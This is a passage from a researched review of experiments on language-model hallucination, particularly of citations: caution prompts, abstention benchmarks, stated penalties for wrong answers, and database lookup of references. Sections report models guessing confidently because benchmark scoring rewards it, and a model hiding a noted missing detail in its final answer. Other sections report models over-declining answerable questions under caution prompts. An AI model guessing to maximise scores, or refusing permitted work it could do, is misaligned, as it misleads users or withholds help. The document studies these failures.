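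*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions, only ten of which were answerable. In the others, the context lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt required a confident answer that the evidence couldn't support. Hintsanen then repeated the test with a system prompt telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

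| Model | False answers without the instruction | False answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined only one of the ten answerable questions. But this was a small, handmade test of old models with only one wording of the instruction. Without the instruction, more than half of GPT-4o mini's false answers came from the ten questions with contradictory sources, where it picked one source's answer instead of declining. Those questions test whether a model can spot a contradiction between two passages, which has little to do with remembering a paper.

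Hintsanen also gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, with no accompanying evidence. Without the instruction, the models answered every question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100, while GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, because the model had been given no evidence. The test shows that two of the models obeyed the instruction, but not that they could tell which answers they knew. A model that refused every question would be useless to someone looking for references.

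A much larger test also found that prompting helps. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline or challenge because they have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. Their system prompt included an instruction to respond "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient. With this prompt, models abstained more often on unanswerable questions without refusing many more answerable ones.

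But the prompt also told the model to question false assumptions, ask for clarification and mention when its knowledge might be out of date. Each of these instructions matches a type of question in the test, so we can't credit the improvement to the sentence about guessing alone. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend such prompts as a practical aid but doubt that they fix the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

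### Warnings without a way to decline

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, varied the strength of the warning. They asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 1. The questions require knowledge from memory, although the right answer is among the options. One version had no warning. The mildest warning mentioned that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest ended "If uncertain, answer cautiously." The table compares no warning with the strongest warning. Confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8, shown as a share of all questions.

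| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 0.809 → 0.798 | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 0.909 → 0.895 | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.901 → 0.860 | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 0.908 → 0.895 | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 0.987 → 0.971 | 49.8% → 49.2% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that warnings don't meaningfully improve the models' behaviour. That is fair for Llama and Mistral, but when warned, GPT-4o made over a quarter fewer confident errors and GPT-4o mini about a third fewer. Most of this drop came from lower confidence in wrong answers, since overall accuracy barely changed. The models had no option to decline to answer, so they could express caution only through the confidence figure.

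In a separate test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose it only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5 chose it for 19.2% of questions, about half as often as GPT-4o, although its average confidence was much lower. But the new option was not quite accurate, because the questions contained as much information as before and only the list of answers had changed. A model that picked the nearest remaining answer may have misunderstood the task as well as misjudged its own knowledge.

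### Threshold and discrimination

A caution prompt can reduce false answers in two ways. It can raise the level of apparent confidence the model needs before it answers, or it can help the model better distinguish the papers it can recall from those it can't.

Suppose a model can recall 40 of 100 papers. Without a prompt to say when it is unsure, it answers questions about 38 of those and 45 of the other 60, so 54% of its answers are false. With the prompt, it answers questions about 30 of the papers it can recall and 27 of the others. The prompt removes 18 false answers and 8 correct ones, but 47% of the remaining answers are still false.

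A higher threshold is enough to explain this change. Imagine that each paper has a familiarity score inside the model. The scores of papers it can't recall follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of papers it can recall follow the same curve centred on 0.9. If the model answers whenever the score is above t, then

share of recallable papers answered = 1 − Φ(t − 0.9)

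share of other papers answered = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold of −0.7 gives 38 right answers and 45 false ones, as in the example. Raising it to 0.12 gives 31 and 27, almost exactly the result of the caution prompt, although the scores themselves haven't changed.

| | Right answers | False answers | Declined | Share of answers that are false |
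|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution prompt | 38 | 45 | 17 | 54% |
| Caution prompt | 30 | 27 | 43 | 47% |
| Very high threshold (1.5) | 11 | 4 | 85 | 27% |
| No caution prompt, better signal | 38 | 21 | 41 | 36% |

In the last row, the two curves are 2 standard deviations apart instead of 0.9. Without any caution prompt, the model keeps all 38 right answers and gives fewer than half as many false ones. With the weaker signal of 0.9, even a model that declines 85 of the 100 requests gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

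The numbers are made up, but the weaker signal is realistic. Its AUC is 0.74, about the same as the best signal of a wrong answer that Ferrando and colleagues found inside a small Gemma model.

### How many right answers are lost

A caution prompt can shift a real model's threshold so far that it declines almost everything. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested one on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the image didn't contain the answer, and ended "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer." The paper also tested a text version on Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model. The table shows how often each model declined when it should have, and how often it was right when an answer existed, with and without the prompt.

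| Model and task | Declined when it should (%) | Right when it could answer (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, altered questions or images | 33.2 → 93.8 | 37.5 → 6.1 | 70.7 → 99.9 |
| LLaVA, correct option missing | 32.3 → 56.1 | 81.1 → 75.7 | 113.4 → 131.8 |
| LLaVA, options don't fit the question | 65.3 → 87.2 | 78.8 → 73.8 | 144.1 → 161.0 |
| LLaVA, question doesn't fit the image | 78.1 → 97.1 | 76.3 → 63.0 | 154.4 → 160.1 |
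| Qwen, mathematics | 71.0 → 82.4 | 71.3 → 67.5 | 142.3 → 149.9 |
| Qwen, questions that combine several facts | 83.3 → 90.9 | 48.3 → 36.0 | 131.6 → 126.9 |

In the top row, LLaVA declined nearly all the unanswerable questions, but it also lost about five in six of its right answers. Its two scores sum to 99.9, almost the same as the 100 that a program would get by declining everything (100 in the first column and 0 in the second).

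In four of the other five rows, the sum rose, so the prompt added more correct refusals than it removed right answers. This doesn't prove that the prompt improved discrimination. In the example with 100 papers, the prompt changes only the threshold, yet the same sum rises from 120 to 130 because the original threshold was too low. In the last row, the prompt removed more right answers than it added correct refusals.

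Hasanov and colleagues judge each method mainly by the harmonic mean of the two scores, a kind of average that is low when either score is low:

harmonic mean = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

The prompt lowered the figure in the top row from 35.2 to 11.5, but the figure for mathematics rose from 71.1 to 74.2. The six tasks are only analogous to recalling references, and both models are small, but the results show that similar instructions can have very different effects on different tasks.

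### Doubt that is missing or unused

A model can follow an instruction to admit doubt only if it has some internal signal that distinguishes the papers it can recall from those it can't. Earlier experiments found such signals, but they are imperfect. They can also be missing for a particular error, as when GPT-4 named the same two authors every time for a book that doesn't exist. Weak or missing signals could plausibly explain why caution prompts leave so many false references. To test this, researchers would have to measure the signal and the effect of the prompt on the same papers, and none of these studies did.

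Sometimes a model expresses doubt and then answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before the final answer. They compared two such models with the ordinary models each was built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Reasoning version (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
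| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Reasoning version (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate but lowered their abstention rates by 20 and 28 percentage points. One question was about how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, but it left out the ladder's length. In its working, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing and tried different values. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of the missing length. Longer working generally made the models more accurate on the mathematics and science questions, but their abstention rates stayed the same or fell.

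This doesn't hold for every reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The system prompt also increased abstention in reasoning models, so they could still decline after their training. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

*GhostCite* (2026) reports that prompting 13 models to reason step by step did not consistently change their rates of invalid citations, which ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The paper concludes that the main limit is the models' knowledge of the literature, which no prompt can change. A prompt could still change how often they decline to give a citation.

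### Abstention as a learned pattern

A model may also decline to answer because the prompt's wording suggests it should. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed facts, asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell from about 79% to 59%. GPT-5.4 nano, the most affected model, chose it for 69.4% of the questions in one of the two question sets.

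When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word about as often as they had chosen "Unknown". The researchers then removed this third option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, and the models answered about 66% of them correctly. The researchers argue that training teaches models to imitate the surface pattern of abstention as well as to express real uncertainty.

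The experiments show that an extra option can make models decline questions they would otherwise get right. The idea that models are responding to a surface pattern is a conjecture, and some of the results fit another explanation, that models guess what the extra option is for. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean", the odd third option, as a "placeholder for uncertainty". The questions came from public collections that normally include "Unknown" as an answer, which may have made the option's purpose easier to guess.

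The abstentions also contained real information. Someone who guesses on true-or-false questions gets 50% right, so an accuracy of 66% is what we would expect if the models could solve about a third of the questions and guessed the rest:

0.32 + (0.68 × 0.5) = 0.66

By the same averages, the models were right on about 91% of the questions they still answered, compared with 79% of all questions before the extra option was added. So the option screened out harder questions, but it also removed many right answers. It made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, and larger models were less likely to abstain unnecessarily.

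This experiment didn't test recall of references. But if the same thing happens with references, a user who adds "or say you don't know" will get more refusals partly because the phrase suggests them, and some of those refusals will be for papers the model could have recalled.

### A title once begun

Another conjecture is that a model can't easily stop once it has started a reference. After the first few words of a title, the most probable next words are usually the rest of the title, and an admission of doubt there would be very unusual. Lindsey and colleagues described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to supply a title once it had begun a sentence naming a paper by Karpathy.

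This is plausible for later parts of a reference or for the last items in a long list. It is a less convincing explanation of why a model starts an answer at all. Nguyen and colleagues could use a model's scores for the first token to predict, nearly always correctly, whether it would answer or abstain. DeepSeek-V3 could also have started its reply to the birthday question with "I" instead of "0" or "1".

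The proof by Kalai and colleagues applies regardless of the order in which a model writes, so false answers can't be explained entirely by openings that the model can't complete correctly, such as "Adam Kalai was born on". But Kalai and colleagues also allow that a model's design can cause further errors, so the proof doesn't rule out that such openings contribute. A direct test would put the first few words of a false title in the model's reply and measure how often a caution prompt still made it stop.

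### Whether the instruction is worth adding

Caution prompts are still useful despite their weaknesses. In the example with 100 papers, the share of answers that are false falls by only 7 percentage points, but the number of false answers falls by 40%, from 45 to 27. Someone who plans to look up every reference would have 26 fewer to check, including 18 false ones.

The instruction is less useful to someone looking for little-known work. If familiarity determines which papers a model declines to answer about, the 8 right answers it loses will tend to be about the papers it remembers least well. Many of those will be obscure, and the famous papers it still answers about are easier to find without a chatbot.

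The wording of the rest of the request also matters. Naser asked for confidence and at least eight papers, and a model that was sure of only three could not satisfy both. Asking for up to eight papers and explicitly allowing fewer or none would at least remove that conflict, although Naser didn't test this.

Even a clear instruction to decline when unsure doesn't specify how confident the model must be to answer. A model that is 60% confident in a title could reasonably answer or decline, depending on how much harm a false reference would do. Some prompts try to settle this by stating a penalty for wrong answers.

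## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it declines, so answering gives a higher expected score even when p is 1%. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because developers tune and select them by such scores.

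They checked how common this scoring is in ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from four well-known leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In SWE-bench, for example, a model has to fix software faults, and admitting that it can't scores the same as a failed fix. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help solve the problem, so "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

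Ten benchmarks are a small sample, though they include some of the best known. Kalai and colleagues also don't measure how much these scores affected any particular model's training, so they are inferring from the incentives that the scoring leads models to guess.

### How often models guess

Models with similar accuracy scores can differ widely in how often they guess. In the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues gave several models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling them how answers would be scored. For the last four models below, the shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from published scores and could be off by about a percentage point.

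| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the company's later GPT-5 mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess because only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5 mini declined to answer just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

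GPT-5 mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. When it was free to decline, 43% of its answers had been right. It had therefore been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though declining lowered its accuracy score, which is a counterexample to any strong version of the scoring argument.

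Some later models still guess a great deal. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It measures a tendency to guess, so a model with a high rate can still be right more often than its rivals. All three companies have since released newer models.

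### Are false answers shameless guesses?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander extends the comparison with exams. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, but when he couldn't remember a name he didn't write "John Smith", although doing so might have earned him an extra point or so over the years. He thinks most students don't invent whole essays because they would be embarrassed. Language models have no shame, he argues, and their training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones, so they guess however poor the odds. In his view, guessing is the default, and models sometimes decline to answer because companies reduce the guessing in post-training.

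One of several objections in the comments on Astral Codex Ten is that pretraining does punish wrong guesses, because the less probability the model gave to the actual next token, the larger the penalty. If a model puts 90% on "Smith" and the next word is "Jones", it gave "Jones" at most 10%, for a penalty of at least 2.3. If it had given each name 50%, the penalty would have been 0.69. This objection is correct. Wrong guesses go unpenalized in accuracy tests and in any post-training that copies their scoring, which is where Kalai and colleagues locate the problem.

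Alexander also believes that a model knows when it is guessing, because researchers have seen features related to deception become active while models hallucinate. One commenter replied that human brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people are equally convinced of both, so a difference inside a model doesn't prove that the model knows it is guessing. Some false references also don't look like long-shot guesses. GPT-4 named the same two authors every time for a book that doesn't exist, as it would have for a real one.

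### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will score its answers. The prompt would state a threshold t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

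Answering beats declining when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above the stated threshold.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right about a title would score 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should decline. The table shows the same model at other thresholds.

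| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 67%. The *Nature* version gives the correct figure, 3, and also describes an equivalent system in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a mistake earns nothing.

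Some exams for people penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Tests of language models have used penalties too, but usually without mentioning them in the prompt. The model then can't adjust to them, and developers can reasonably disagree about how cautious it should be. In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues say the widely used benchmarks should change, because a few separate tests of hallucination won't be enough if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

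The rule sets the threshold for answering, but the model still has to estimate p, the probability that its answer is correct. In Alrajeh's test on data-protection laws, models stated an average confidence of 0.91 in false citations. A model with that much confidence in a false citation would give it at a threshold of 0.75 and lose 3 points each time.

### Four models that were told the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA questions with the scoring stated in the prompt, at each of the four thresholds in the table above. The next table shows the average score per question with a 1-point penalty for each mistake. For the last column, each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they didn't, the researchers recorded "I don't know".

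| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's score, and the models generally declined to answer more often at higher thresholds. But they still answered far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

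The agreement check shows how accuracy scores can discourage a useful technique. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also its right answers from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy too, so a developer ranking models by accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out. With a stated penalty, the check improved all four models' scores. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped with a stated penalty of zero, but there they used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers and never declined to answer.

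This experiment tests only the incentive, so it doesn't show that developers would eventually train more cautious models if benchmarks stated their penalties. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

### I-CALM

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) added payoffs to an ordinary prompt without changing the model. Their main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects. The prompt set the scores at 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It also included a request for a confidence score from 0 to 1 and five principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

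With these payoffs, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. That exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7.

After any "I don't know", the model also had to write its best guess. Zong and colleagues counted the question as declined, but used the guess to check whether the model would have been right. The table shows results per 100 questions for GPT-5 mini with its reasoning set to a minimum. Each row adds something to the prompt in the row above. (An appendix lists this model under the identifier for GPT-5.5, which is probably a slip.)

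| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Add confidence and payoffs for right and wrong answers | 43.6 | 41.2 | 15.2 |
| Add 0.4 points for "I don't know" | 40.1 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| Add the five principles (I-CALM) | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 |

The full prompt removed 60% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones, so the share of answers that were right rose from 48% to 64%. But the prompt didn't improve GPT-5 mini's recall. Counting its best guesses, the model was right on about 45% of the questions with or without the principles.

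The request for a confidence figure kept GPT-5 mini from declining too often. Without it, the model answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%. Zong and colleagues tried a plain prompt telling models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. With I-CALM, Llama answered 45%, but about half of those answers were wrong.

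### Better discrimination or more caution?

Zong and colleagues score how well a model chooses what to decline as the share of its wrong answers that it withheld minus the share of its right answers that it withheld. Best guesses count as withheld answers. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 0.21 with payoffs for right and wrong answers to 0.38 with a reward for declining, and to 0.44 with the principles.

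As in the example with 100 papers, a higher threshold alone can raise this score. The two bell curves from that example offer a way to separate caution from discrimination. If familiarity scores for right and wrong answers follow such curves, the distance between the curves is

distance = Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers withheld) + Φ⁻¹(share of right answers given)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the curve. For the last two rows of the table above, the shares are 0.481 and 0.900, then 0.636 and 0.808. The distances are 1.23 and 1.22. By this estimate, the principles made GPT-5 mini more cautious without improving its discrimination. The distance before the reward for declining was 1.12, so the reward may have helped slightly.

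Unlike this calculation, the following comparison doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the curves. Zong and colleagues asked each model for its confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles, then kept its most confident answers, matching the number that I-CALM produced. The table shows the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Model | Most confident answers | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.3% | 35.5% |
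| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 51.5% |

I-CALM did worse than this simpler method for GPT-5 mini and clearly better for Llama, while the small difference for Gemini could be due to chance. Zong and colleagues report that, when the number of answers was held equal, I-CALM improved their score for how well a model chooses which questions to decline by an average of 28.7%. The score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

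### Do models use the numbers?

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 58.9% of the questions when "I don't know" earned 0.2 points and 60.5% when it earned 0.8. The higher reward raises the break-even chance of being right from 60% to 90%, so the model should have answered less often if it based its decision to answer on its chances and the payoffs.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, without the principles. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 should have made the model decline unless it was more than 99% sure. It still answered about 69% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed (41.8% and 42.5%). When "I don't know" was worth 40 points and a right answer only 1, declining was always the better choice. The model declined much more often, but still gave about two-thirds of its right answers.

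GPT-5 mini therefore declined more often once the prompt mentioned a reward for declining, and more often still when that reward was extremely large, but it hardly responded to smaller changes in the reward or to a much larger penalty. Under the stated rules, it earned about 4,823 points with the full prompt, fewer than the 5,707 it would have earned by declining every question. Gemini and Llama would also have earned more by always declining.

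### Obscure facts and references

A stated payoff helps with obscure facts but leaves many errors. Zong and colleagues looked separately at the third of PopQA questions whose answers had the fewest Wikipedia page views. On these questions, 65% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when the prompt gave payoffs only for right and wrong answers, compared with 53% with the full I-CALM prompt.

The prompt helped even less on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered every question, and 87% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered about a quarter fewer questions, but 87% of its answers were still wrong. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 mini had declined 63% of the original SimpleQA questions without being prompted to. Zong and colleagues kept its reasoning to a minimum and required a fixed answer format, and either could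 explain the difference.

Neither group tested references, where it is less clear what counts as a wrong answer. A reference with the right title but other details wrong may still help someone find the paper, but it would put errors in a bibliography. A model might be 90% likely to get the title right and only 30% likely to get every detail right. At a threshold of 0.75, it should answer if only the title counts and decline if every detail does, so the prompt would have to specify which details matter as well as how heavily mistakes are penalized.

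## Letting the model look the paper up

In May 2025, a lawyer for Anthropic had to explain to a federal court in California why the company had cited an article that didn't seem to exist. Music publishers were suing Anthropic for copyright infringement, and the citation appeared in a data scientist's sworn statement about the margin of error to allow when sampling rare events. The lawyer, Dukanovic (2025), wrote in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that a colleague had found a supporting article through Google, and that she then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The website Chat GPT Is Eating the World printed Claude's citation beside the correct one in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025).

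| | As filed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" | "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" |
| Journal and year | *The American Statistician*, 2024 | The same |
| Link | Leads to the real article | The same |

The citation in the Anthropic expert's declaration is a corrupted reference, because its link leads to a real article. Without the link, it would look fabricated. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025), a Google search found no other mention of the cited title.

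Claude had the link but may not have used the article, and Dukanovic doesn't mention whether it opened the page. The DOI in the link contains the journal's serial number and the year, so Claude could have worked out the journal and the year from the address alone. The address doesn't indicate the title or the authors, so if Claude never saw the page, it had to supply those from memory, as it would for a reference with no link.

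The lawyers' check failed too. They opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers by hand, but didn't notice that the article's title and authors differed from those in the citation. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reports that the judge struck the paragraph citing the article and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole statement.

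### Accuracy with search turned on

That was one request to one chatbot. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested how often models make such mistakes when they can search the web. BibTeX is a file format that stores each detail of a reference in its own field. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for BibTeX entries for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing:

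- 393 popular papers, among the most cited from 2010 to 2022
- 347 little-cited papers, from the bottom quarter of their journal or conference, most with only a handful of citations
- 191 recent papers, from 2025 and 2026, nearly all too new for the models to have learned in training

Each request gave the paper's title and first author. The models searched the web for 97% of the requests. The table shows how often they got each field right.

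| Field | All papers | Popular | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
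| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| All fields, including type of publication | 83.6% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Only 50.9% of entries had every field right, but about 60% of the faulty fields were missing rather than false. The models invented 1.8% of all fields and took another 1.0% from a different paper. Many of the title errors were small differences in formatting. The figures for authors cover only the first surname. When the researchers required every author's surname, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, most often because the model had left out co-authors.

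Models were less accurate on recent papers than on popular ones, and the researchers conclude that models still rely heavily on memory when they can search. Memory probably explains some of the drop, but recent papers are also harder to find. On AI papers, GPT-5's accuracy was 59.7% for those from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. OpenAI says the model's knowledge ends in October 2024, before either group came out, so memory is unlikely to explain that difference. Search engines had probably not indexed many of the newest papers yet.

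The search tool also made a large difference. Accuracy was 39 points lower on recent papers than on popular ones for Claude and 35 points lower for GPT-5, but only 10 points lower for Gemini. GPT-5 consulted by far the most sources, a median of 50 per request compared with 8 for Gemini, so its trouble with recent papers wasn't due to a lack of searching.

The researchers also think models often find the right page and then write the details from memory. That would fit the court case, but the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail or reconstructed it.

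### Which details fail together

When a model got the journal wrong, it also got the DOI wrong 98% of the time. When it got the year wrong, it also got the journal wrong 87% of the time. When it got the first author wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, but when it got the title wrong, the first author was wrong only 33% of the time, because many title errors were minor.

A reference can have several details wrong at once because the model has returned a different paper. The researchers asked GPT-5 for a little-cited 2016 paper by Yamashita and colleagues on cancer recurrence after kidney surgery. It returned another paper on the same disease, with the same first author and year but in a different journal. Someone checking only the first author and year would have accepted it.

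But clear substitutions like this were rare. The researchers found 14 among the 1,372 entries with at least one error, and 11 of those were for little-cited papers or papers in medicine. About two-thirds of the faulty entries had only one or two wrong or missing fields. In at least 23 cases, the model returned no usable entry, so every field counted as wrong. This also makes errors in different fields appear to occur together.

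An isolated error can look precise. For a well-known 2012 paper on social networks, Gemini got every identifying detail right but gave the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The researchers think it remembered the paper's length but not its position in the volume. It could also have copied the range from a web page with the same mistake.

### Looking up the record by its identifier

Publishers register a paper's DOI with an agency such as Crossref, together with the title, authors and other details. A program can submit the DOI and get this record back without using a language model. The lookup is deterministic, so the same DOI returns the same record unless someone edits it. The researchers wrote a program called clibib that does this through the server behind Zotero, a free reference manager, and tried it in two ways.

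In the first, the model searched the web for the paper's DOI or address, submitted that to clibib, and wrote the entry using the record it got back, all in one pass. In the second, the model wrote an entry using web search alone. A separate program then fetched the record and checked that the titles roughly matched. Finally, the model received both the entry and the record, with instructions to replace the entry's details with the record's.

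| Share of fields correct | Search only | Model runs the lookup | Separate lookup, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

With the separate lookup, the share of entries with every field right rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The researchers attribute its advantage to the order of the steps, which may well help, since a model that only has to compare two entries has less to get wrong. The separate lookup introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the model ran the lookup itself.

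But the comparison favored the separate program, which took each paper's address or DOI from the researchers' own list, while the model had to find it. When GPT-5 ran the lookup itself, it corrected 15% of the fields it had taken from a different paper, while the separate program corrected 57%. A correct identifier would fix this kind of mistake. The 78.3% is therefore a fair guide for someone who already has the right DOI, but too optimistic for someone who has only a title.

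Lookup is especially useful for obscure papers because a database needs only one record of a paper to find it. When the models ran the lookup, it returned a record for 90.8% of requests about little-cited papers and 89.4% of those about popular ones. Accuracy also improved most for little-cited papers, from 79.6% of fields correct to 87.0%, compared with a rise from 92.5% to 94.3% for popular papers.

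A model can still introduce errors when it rewrites a good record. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions. With web search, 28.2% of its BibTeX entries were perfect. When it looked up the records in a database but wrote the entries itself, it dropped the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time. When a program exported the records directly, 82.7% of the entries were perfect.

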